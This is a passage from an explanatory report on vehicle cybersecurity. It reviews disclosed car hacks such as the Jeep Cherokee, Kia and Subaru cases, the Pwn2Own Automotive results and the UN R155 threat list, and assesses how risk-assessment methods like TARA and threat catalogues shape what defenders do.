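| 2014 Infiniti Q50 | ++ | + | + | Third most |
| 2014 Toyota Prius | + | + | ++ | On neither list |
| 2014 Honda Accord | − | + | + | Third least |
| 2014 Audi A8 | ++ | −− | + | Second least |
| 2014 Dodge Viper | ++ | − | −− | Least hackable |

The Jeep was the only car with the highest rating in every column. Its radio handled Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the mobile connection, and was attached to both of the car's main internal networks, one of which carried messages for the brakes and steering.

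The survey's attack surface column, which reflects the number of wireless connections, did little to distinguish this car from the others. Twelve of the 14 cars from 2014 and 2015 got the highest rating there, including the two that the survey considered hardest to hack. This car stood out because of its ratings in the other two columns, which describe what an attacker can do after getting in.

### The Jeep on the motorway

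Miller and Valasek then bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes how they controlled parts of it over the mobile network.

The radio ran a service that let programs send each other commands. Other devices on the car's Wi-Fi could reach this service, and the researchers later found that devices on Sprint's mobile network could too. The researchers used the service to run their own code on the radio's main chip. That chip could not send messages on the car's internal networks, but a second chip could, so they used the first to install altered software on the second. They could then send whatever messages they liked.

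Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reports that in a demonstration the researchers took over the Jeep's air conditioning, radio and wipers, then shut off its engine on a highway. Steering was harder to control because the parking-assist computer kept sending its own messages, and the system shut down when it received conflicting ones. The researchers first had to stop that computer's messages with a diagnostic command, which limited the attack to low speeds. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that the cars' safety systems mitigated this type of attack but did not completely prevent it.

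Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014 and about the mobile route in May 2015. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published the story. By 24 July, Sprint had blocked the port the service used, and Fiat Chrysler had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The company mailed owners a USB device with the new software.

A scan before the patch found eight open ports on the car's Wi-Fi, and a scan afterwards found all eight blocked. The patch applied Howard's remedy of closing entry points that customers do not need. Sprint's block protected even cars whose owners had not installed the patch. Attackers could then reach those cars only from close by, over Wi-Fi or through a small private mobile transmitter.

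The manufacturer reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that 1,397,612 of the 1,416,832 recalled vehicles (98.6%) had been repaired (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 2017). When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, it recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident it listed was the researchers' demonstration. A second recall for the same kind of weakness covered another 7,810 vehicles (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508*, 2016).

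### Did the survey predict the attack?

Valasek and Miller's survey ranked the Jeep first, and a year later they hacked one. This does not show that the ranking was accurate, because they chose the Jeep for its rank and because they could afford one with the features they wanted. They did not put the same effort into hacking an Audi A8 for comparison. The Jeep hack would have succeeded even if they could have broken into any car on the list with enough work.

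The survey also involved more hands-on work with the Jeep than with the other cars. It includes a July 2014 scan of a Jeep's Wi-Fi, so somebody had connected to one before publication. The scan shows two open ports, including 6667, which Sprint blocked a year later. The scanning program tentatively identified 6667 as a chat service. Miller and Valasek had therefore published the port number before they knew what it would let them do. The first scan checked only 1,000 ports, and the later one found six more open, although the car's software may have changed in between.

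Some of the survey's claims held up. It called the mobile connection the "holy grail" of car attacks because of its range, and the Jeep attack used that connection. It identified the radio as the link between the outside world and the brakes and steering, and warned that attackers could use parking assistance to turn the wheel. But the documents did not reveal a second chip inside the radio. The researchers describe exploiting this chip as a further stage of the attack, so a connection shown on the diagram was again also a barrier.

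It is harder to show that low-ranked cars were safer. The survey called the Dodge Viper the least hackable car, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) includes the 2013 to 2015 Viper among the vehicles recalled for security flaws in their radios. This doesn't refute the ranking, because the Viper's radio sat apart from its brakes and the car had few features that let a computer steer or stop it. An attacker might have got into the Viper just as easily but achieved much less.

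The survey thus predicted the later stages of the attack better than the first. It warned that the car that looked most susceptible might be quite secure, and that the one that looked safest might be trivial to exploit. A fair test of the ranking would give several teams the same time and money to attack cars from both ends, without telling them which end each car came from.

### Contests with prizes

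Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest held in Tokyo since January 2024, pays researchers for previously unknown flaws in car equipment. The organisers pass the flaws to the manufacturers. At the first contest, the French team Synacktiv broke into a Tesla's modem and infotainment system, while most other entries attacked home chargers and car radios.

*Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that researchers found 39 flaws in the first two days of the second contest. Successful attacks on the third day included ones on a ChargePoint charger and a Sony infotainment system. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports 76 flaws and $1,047,000 in prizes for the third contest. Researchers found 37 of those flaws on the first day. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) reports that they broke into infotainment systems, chargers and Tesla interfaces that day.

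VicOne, which hosts the contest and sells protection against car hacking, concludes that the risk now extends across the whole industry, but the results support a narrower claim. Many of the targets are radios that people buy separately and fit to their cars. A team that takes over an Alpine or Kenwood radio has completed the first of Miller and Valasek's three stages, and whether it could reach the brakes depends on the car. A flaw in a home charger may let an attacker into the owner's home network without affecting the car.

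The charger cases do support one early list of entry points. In 2011, when few people owned an electric car, Checkoway and colleagues wrote that an attacker who compromised a charging station might attack the cars connected to it. Miller and Valasek's 2014 tables have no row for charging.

The contest also records "collisions", which VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026) defines as attempts that use a flaw another entrant had found or that was already known. Several of that day's successes combined new flaws with known ones. If two teams find the same flaw independently, a criminal could probably find it too, so manufacturers have good reason to repair those flaws first. Unlike most research papers, the contest publishes failures. The first result Childs lists for 2026 is a team's failed attempt to break into a Kenwood radio.

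### Company websites and a traffic cone

An attacker can also control a car without finding any flaw in the car itself, by getting the manufacturer's servers to send the commands. In September 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers reported that they could unlock, start and locate Kia cars knowing only the licence plate. They registered on a website meant for dealers and used that access to add themselves to a car's account. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah reported a similar attack on Subaru's service. They took over an employee's account on a staff website, which let them unlock and start cars and see a year of a car's location history. Both companies fixed their websites before the researchers published.

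Cryptography inside the car does not stop this kind of attack, because the command really does come from the manufacturer's server. One flaw on a website can also expose millions of cars at once, and the attacker doesn't need to learn how any of them works. But the manufacturer can repair the website in a day without recalling any cars. The attackers could send only the commands in the owner's phone app, so they could steal from people or follow them but could not steer their cars.

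In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who objected to robotaxis used a much simpler attack. They placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise vehicles, which stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. Under STRIDE, this is denial of service. The lists of entry points for vehicles include nothing quite like it, although Maple's group did mention covering a sensor.

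Stopping a car by placing a cone on its bonnet is hard to prevent because stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object there. A car that ignored the cone might also ignore a person lying on the bonnet. Operators can send staff to remove the cone, but a few dozen people with cones could stop cars faster than staff could free them.

### How many attacks used a learned component

The table includes the Tesla attack by Tencent's researchers, which served earlier as a test of Maple's plan.

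| Case | Entry point | Consequence | Repair | Component exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkoway, CD and song file | Media player | Control of the car | Not published in detail | Conventional software |
| Checkoway, mechanics' device | Workshop Wi-Fi | Control of every car serviced | Not published in detail | Conventional software |
| Checkoway, Bluetooth | Telematics unit | Control of the car | Not published in detail | Conventional software |
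| Checkoway, telephone call | Telematics unit | Control of the car | Not published in detail | Conventional software |
| Tencent, Tesla | Wi-Fi and browser | Messages on the internal network | Code signing | Conventional software |
| Miller and Valasek, Jeep | Mobile network | Engine off, steering at low speed | Ports closed, recall | Conventional software |
| Pwn2Own Automotive | Radios, chargers, Tesla interfaces | Control of the device | Flaws reported to makers | Conventional software |
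| Kia and Subaru | Company websites | Cars unlocked and located | Websites corrected | Conventional software |
| Robotaxis in San Francisco | Sensors | Cars stopped | Someone removes the cone | Unclear |

Eight of the nine rows involve conventional software. In the ninth, outsiders cannot tell whether a neural network classified the cone as an obstacle or a simple rule stopped the car because a sensor was blocked. In the clearest case so far of a learned component failing in a production car, Wang's group kept a stop sign from appearing on one car's display.

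The count reflects how people have attacked cars more than which components are weakest. The saloon from 2011 had almost no learned components to attack. The Jeep had a camera that detected lane markings, but its radio gave the researchers more control from farther away. An attacker who can send messages directly to the engine has little reason to fool the camera. Attackers may have more reason to do so as manufacturers close ports and separate their networks, because the camera must still take in whatever is in front of it.

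The choice of cars also affects which entry points are found. Miller and Valasek left some manufacturers out of their survey partly because their websites were too difficult to navigate. Checkoway's group bought spare radios and telematics units online to replace the ones they ruined. That would be difficult with the driving computer of a robotaxi that isn't for sale. At Pwn2Own, the organisers choose the equipment and set the prizes, so the 76 flaws partly reflect those choices. A camera that misreads a sign in certain light is also harder to judge in a timed contest than a radio that runs an attacker's code.

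Disclosure is also uneven. Checkoway's paper does not name the car, and Miller and Valasek complained that this made the work hard to build on. Researchers publish successful attacks to warn drivers and build their reputations, while a thief who finds a flaw keeps it secret. The activists are the only people in the table who acted without wanting the problem fixed, and the public knows about the cones because the activists wanted publicity. A robotaxi company could check its records for how often its cars stop for no clear reason and whether those stops cluster in particular places, which might reveal an unannounced attack on perception.

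## Whether lists of entry points change what defenders do

Two researchers ranked the Jeep as the easiest car to hack in a survey, but Fiat Chrysler closed its open ports only after they had broken in. A list of entry points can improve security before an attack only if it includes the places attackers use, it helps defenders decide which to protect first, and somebody then adopts a control that works.

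The car industry is the best place to look for evidence because, since July 2022, carmakers in much of the world have had to work through a published list of threats before selling a new type of car.

### The threats carmakers have to consider

The list is in Annex 5 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets common vehicle rules for the countries that apply them. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, which an authority reassesses at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer also needs an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers every listed threat and any other relevant risk. If the assessment leaves out a listed threat, the authority must refuse approval.

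Annex 5 lists 69 examples of attacks and weaknesses, according to *Identifying Cybersecurity Focus Areas in Connected Cars* (2022). They include staff who abuse their access to a server, forged radio messages, infected USB sticks, and debug ports that engineers forgot to remove. The annex pairs these threats with 23 mitigations. Manufacturers must apply the listed mitigation where it is relevant, and find another one where it is irrelevant or insufficient.

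Some of the mitigations are much more specific than others. M10 requires the vehicle to check that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered, which a tester can verify by sending a forged one. M23 requires manufacturers to follow best practice, and it is the main mitigation for eight entries. One of these is "superfluous internet ports left open", which describes the Jeep's flaw almost exactly, but the annex does not require the manufacturer to close them.

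### A false green light and an altered stop sign

Carmakers usually do the risk assessment with the method in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). This method, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), has seven activities. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes them and the standard's example scales.

On one of these scales, the analyst rates an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A matrix then combines feasibility with impact. For a severe impact, the risk is 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 2 at very low.

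The table applies this to two threats from earlier sections. The points are illustrative.

| Step | False green light by radio | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The traffic light's state, as planning receives it | The label "stop sign", as planning receives it |
| Threat scenario | A transmitter poses as the junction's equipment | A sticker makes the detector miss the sign |
| Impact | Severe: a collision at the junction | Severe: the same |
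| Attack path | V2X receiver, traffic light component, planning | Camera, detector, tracking, planning |
| Feasibility | 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, high | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24, low |
| Risk | 5 | 3 |
| Treatment | Accept only signed messages | No single control |
| Nearest threat in Annex 5 | Forged V2X messages | Interference with sensors, or manipulation of what a sensor collects |
| Mitigation in Annex 5 | M10: check authenticity and integrity | M20: secure systems with remote access. M9: prevent and detect unauthorised access |

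The method works well for the radio message. If the car accepts only signed messages, an attacker may need six months and an expert to get a valid key. That raises the total to about 28 and lowers the risk to 2. An engineer can also test whether the car rejects unsigned messages.

Annex 5 also lists forged satellite signals under M10, which suits them less well. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature for the car to check, so the manufacturer needs another defence, such as comparing the GPS position with the car's own movement.

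Neither mitigation helps with the stop sign, because nobody has gained access to the car and the camera has recorded the sign correctly. UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources to defend against manipulated sensor data, but it says only that this "could" help. The suggestion appears in the rows about falsified mileage and similar fraud, so an engineer who looks up sensor interference would not find it.

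The feasibility points also fit a learned component badly. The total of 24 is for a team that spends months designing a sticker for a particular car. Once that team publishes the design, anyone can print it in an afternoon, which lowers the total to 1 and raises the risk to 5. But the scale measures only the effort of an attack, not how often it succeeds, and Wang and colleagues found that only two of their 30 combinations of car function, attack and model worked on commercial cars. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

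The standard's definition of a weakness, a "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", is broad enough to include a detector that misses altered signs. An analyst who thinks of the sticker can therefore enter it in a TARA, but will get little help with rating or treating it.

### Attacks that came after the list

Annex 5 covers most of the known attacks on production vehicles. Besides the Jeep's ports, it includes diagnostic devices like the one Checkoway's group took over and infected media like their CD. This is weak evidence that the drafters can foresee attacks, because UNECE adopted the regulation in 2020 and they could already have read about these.

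The Kia and Subaru break-ins are a better test because they came later. Both went through company websites, and the annex begins with back-end servers, including unauthorised access over the internet. The list clearly succeeded here, but the break-ins are little evidence of whether the regulation protects cars, because the researchers worked in the United States, which does not apply it.

A carmaker that relied on ISO/SAE 21434 alone might have missed this route, because the standard lets analysts consider back-end servers but leaves them out of its scope. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) reports that the next edition will also exclude external systems but will refer to standards that cover them.

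*Revisiting Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2024), by Jing and other researchers, tested whether a systematic search finds attacks that work. Their tool, CarVal, infers attack paths through a car's networks from facts and rules, much as LAUFEN does for Apollo. They applied it to five real vehicles and successfully carried out attacks along the paths it found, which the studies of Autoware and Apollo did not do. They say earlier research had failed to cover four entry points: the in-car browser, the official phone app, the back-end server and malware inside the car. That is overstated for at least two of them, since Tencent's researchers had already entered a Tesla through its browser and servers come first on UNECE's list.

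Analysts can also use published attacks to correct their idea of where to look. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on car components by people with physical access. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. Annex 5 lists leftover debug ports among its 69 examples but does not indicate that they deserve more attention than the others.

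### Rankings that disagree

The annex gives no order of priority, so others have tried to supply one. *Identifying Cybersecurity Focus Areas in Connected Cars* scored all 69 entries with DREAD, the five-part average that Wong Paz's group used for its 42 threats. In the Wong Paz ranking, six threats tie for first at 3.8, including poisoning the car's decision model. "Machine learning tampering", which also involves altered data, comes last at 2.4, and the only advice for it is to monitor changes in data.

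*Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also uses DREAD, and puts 54% of the risks to vehicles and 53% of those to edge and cloud systems in its middle band, "Warning", so a manufacturer with limited time still has to choose among more than half the list. It scores attacks on cameras at 4.8 out of 5 and lidar spoofing at 4.6, both higher than jamming the car's wireless link (4.2).

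The example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 can give nearly the opposite result. The simplest one looks only at where the attacker has to be. An attack over a wide network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. A second method multiplies four numbers:

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

$V$ stands for the attacker's position, $C$ for the attack's complexity, $P$ for the privileges it needs and $U$ for whether a user has to take part. For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so $E$ cannot exceed 0.91. The standard's example rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, however badly the manufacturer has protected the component. An open debug port that leads to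 a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested secure chip.

A roadside laser does not clearly fit any of the four positions. The attacker never touches the car, so "physical" seems wrong, but the laser is not on a neighbouring network either. If one analyst chooses "physical" and another "adjacent", the first gives the same severe attack a risk of 2 and the second gives it a 4.

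The points method avoids the cap but depends heavily on the assumed attacker. Breier and Hou rated an electromagnetic pulse that makes a processor accept software it should reject. Their feasibility rating ranged across all four levels, depending on whether somebody had already published the technique and whether the attacker could work on their own car or spare part. For a major impact, that range changes the risk from 1 to 4. Bitton's experts agreed closely about attacks on machine learning, but they all answered the same structured questions. Breier and Hou cite an industry critique by Greiner and other researchers, who found that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

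These ratings affect what gets tested, because UNECE tells approval authorities to focus their sample tests on the risks rated high in the assessment. A manufacturer that rates every physical attack as very low therefore makes it less likely that anyone will check its debug ports.

Breier and Hou propose assuming that a component cannot resist a hardware attack until the manufacturer has evidence that it can. The same rule would suit learned perception. An analyst could lower the estimated risk from stickers only after testing them on the actual car, as Wang's group did, and not by assuming that they rarely work.

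### STRIDE joined to a catalogue of attacks

STRIDE lists the kinds of harm an analyst should consider, but not how an attacker would cause them. In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) propose filling that gap with CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. They built a database that links each pattern to STRIDE's categories. An analyst who has identified spoofing over Bluetooth as a threat can look up matching patterns and see each attack's steps, required skill and typical severity.

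Marques and colleagues evaluated the proposal on two scenarios from the standard's example, a headlamp system. In the first, an attacker gets in over Bluetooth and switches the lamps off at night. In the second, a flood of messages leaves the lamps stuck on low beam. The standard's example gives risks of 4 and 2, and the new method gave 3 and 2. The researchers call the lower value for the first scenario possibly more realistic and treat the match on the second as a sign of consistency. No analysts tried the method, so the evaluation cannot show whether it helps anyone find more threats.

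The match is also weak because it depends on how the method scores skill. The method gives 1, 3 or 5 points each for an attack's likelihood and the skill it requires, and a higher total means a more feasible attack. An attack that needs an expert therefore counts as more feasible than an equally likely one that a beginner could carry out. If low skill earned 5 points instead of 1, the second scenario would total 8 instead of 4, its risk would rise to 3, and the results would no longer match.

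The two ratings in that scenario also apply to different attacks. In the standard's example, the attacker goes through the driver's phone and a Bluetooth device in the diagnostic port, then floods the car's internal network. The catalogue pattern, BlueSmacking, overloads the Bluetooth software itself.

Taking the impact from the catalogue also loses information. CAPEC gives an attack the same typical severity whether it switches off the headlamps or the stereo. A TARA rates the harm to people on the road, and that rating is the part of the analysis most specific to cars.

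The headlamp system has a camera that detects oncoming cars, so a light at the roadside might keep the lamps on low beam without any hacking. Marques and colleagues name Bluetooth, the mobile connection and the diagnostic port as possible ways to attack the system, but not the camera. Searching a catalogue for Bluetooth attacks won't lead an analyst to the camera. The link between STRIDE and CAPEC could still save time looking up attack steps once somebody has noticed the entry point.

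### From a risk on paper to a control in the car

A completed TARA protects a vehicle only if someone acts on its results. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews earlier methods and finds that they end with goals, requirements or design patterns, which the system's builders must then turn into rules on the car's network. For the false green light, the goal might be "accept only authentic messages". Someone still has to distribute the keys and decide what the car should do when an authentic message contradicts the camera, the case that Apollo's code handles badly.

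The paper also cites interviews that Jing's group held with 15 practitioners. The practitioners found TARA laborious because they lacked automated tools, and they were dissatisfied with the available threat catalogues. Fifteen people cannot represent an industry, but these practitioners do the work, and their complaint about the catalogues is about the lists themselves.

Researchers can also find listed threats in cars on sale. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) reports that a Tesla would connect to a false mobile base station and expose an identifier that someone could use to track the car. The paper matches these weaknesses to entries in Annex 5, including M10 and the requirement to detect and recover from denial of service. This mapping is the paper's own interpretation, not a ruling by an approval authority, but publishing a list of threats and mitigations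 did not ensure that this car had those mitigations.

The clearest sign that the regulation changes behaviour is that Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024, because its older electronics did not comply and redesigning them would have cost too much. A voluntary list would probably not have had this effect. The withdrawal shows that manufacturers take the regulation seriously, but not that the cars they still sell are harder to attack.

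### What machine learning practitioners do

Machine learning has no equivalent of type approval, so engineers can choose whether to use its catalogues. The best known is ATLAS, which MITRE maintains and which began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and other organisations. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or stealing data, and links them to mitigations and case studies.

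ATLAS pairs poisoned training data with advice on detecting and removing bad examples, and evasion with advice on using several kinds of sensor. These links are a useful start, but the advice does not always apply. A federated server cannot clean examples it never receives, and radar cannot read a stop sign. The links also identify relevant controls without showing how well they work. An engineer who relied on norm clipping, for example, would need to know how little it did against targeted attacks in the FLPoison benchmark.

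In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues showed why people wanted such a catalogue. Of the 28 organisations they interviewed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations worried most about data poisoning, although Bitton's experts later ranked it fairly low.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for a 2022 study of how they think about attacks on machine learning. Many did not separate these attacks from ordinary security problems, and they thought about whole workflows rather than single models. Treating the two kinds of problem together fits the evidence from production vehicles, where attackers almost always got in through ordinary software.

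Grosse and colleagues then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). The respondents worried about unreliable decisions, leaked business information and bias that an attacker might introduce. Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. People who knew more about machine learning security also saw the threats differently. A catalogue might therefore change behaviour by making an attack seem more likely, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the expectation of attack came before the defences.

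In 2024 Grosse's group compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would seldom have. This supports Shejwalkar's complaint that research on federated learning assumed an attacker who controlled a quarter of all clients.

Engineers who know about an attack may still lack the time or authority to prevent it. In a 2023 study, Mink and other researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what kept them from using defences. They found that practitioners lacked training, were not motivated by their employers, had trouble assessing the risk, and worked in organisations that rewarded other goals. A longer list of entry points would help with the training and perhaps a little with assessing the risk, but not with the other barriers.

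### Experiments with analysts

Few of these studies compare people who used a list with people who did not. Experiments on threat analysis come closer. In a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a software system. About a fifth of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats the researchers had identified. The study shows how incomplete an analysis with STRIDE's categories can be, but not whether the students would have done worse without them, because every team used STRIDE.

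De Gramatica and other researchers tested catalogues directly in the same year, with about 15 air traffic management professionals. People without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as those identified by security experts working without one. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The result is still encouraging for a company that cannot hire enough experts, and is the best support here for the claim that lists help people find threats.

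The non-experts had trouble navigating catalogues, especially large, general ones. The experts valued catalogues as a shared vocabulary and a way to check that they had forgotten nothing. Neither experiment involved a learned model or a car, and neither measured whether anyone fixed the threats.

### A shared vocabulary that ages

The experts' view is the strongest argument for Annex 5. A researcher who finds a flaw in a car can cite a numbered threat that the manufacturer, its suppliers and the approval authority can all look up. The authority can also easily see whether an assessment has skipped a threat. Checkoway's group found flaws where code from different suppliers interacted, so a common reference may be worth having even if every company already employs good analysts.

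Critics worry that a list like this turns into paperwork. A manufacturer can answer all 69 entries with references to best practice, and an auditor can confirm that the answers exist without learning whether the car resists an attack. UNECE reduces this risk by requiring tests on a vehicle and yearly reports on whether the mitigations still work. Automotive IQ's *Annex 5 Was Written for a Car. Your Fleet Isn't One* argues that the list fits trucks and buses poorly, although the regulation covers them.

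The regulation changes slowly. Annex 5 still has mitigations for three kinds of data loss that its list of threats omits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, an online record of the regulation's documents, shows that industry associations proposed deleting the table of these mitigations in October 2022. It also lists a French review from November 2022 of whether the regulation suits automated driving. A supplement adopted in 2023 improved the examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), but the 2025 text has no entry for attacks that deceive a vehicle's perception or poison its training data.

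The next change to UN R155 will clarify the regulation's scope without adding an entry on AI. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted the clarification in September 2026, and it goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Krzeszewski expects work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to start in 2026 and take more than three years, and his list of planned changes does not mention AI.

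A related document on assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility" may arrive sooner. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) announces the draft, and Breier and Hou explain the second term as how hard an attack should be once the controls are in place. That would give engineers a target to test against, although for perception it would still need a measure of how often attacks succeed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, already covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, but it mainly addresses failures that happen without an attacker. A carmaker can use it to assess how often a detector misses a dirty stop sign, but will have to assess separately what happens when an attacker chooses where to put the dirt.
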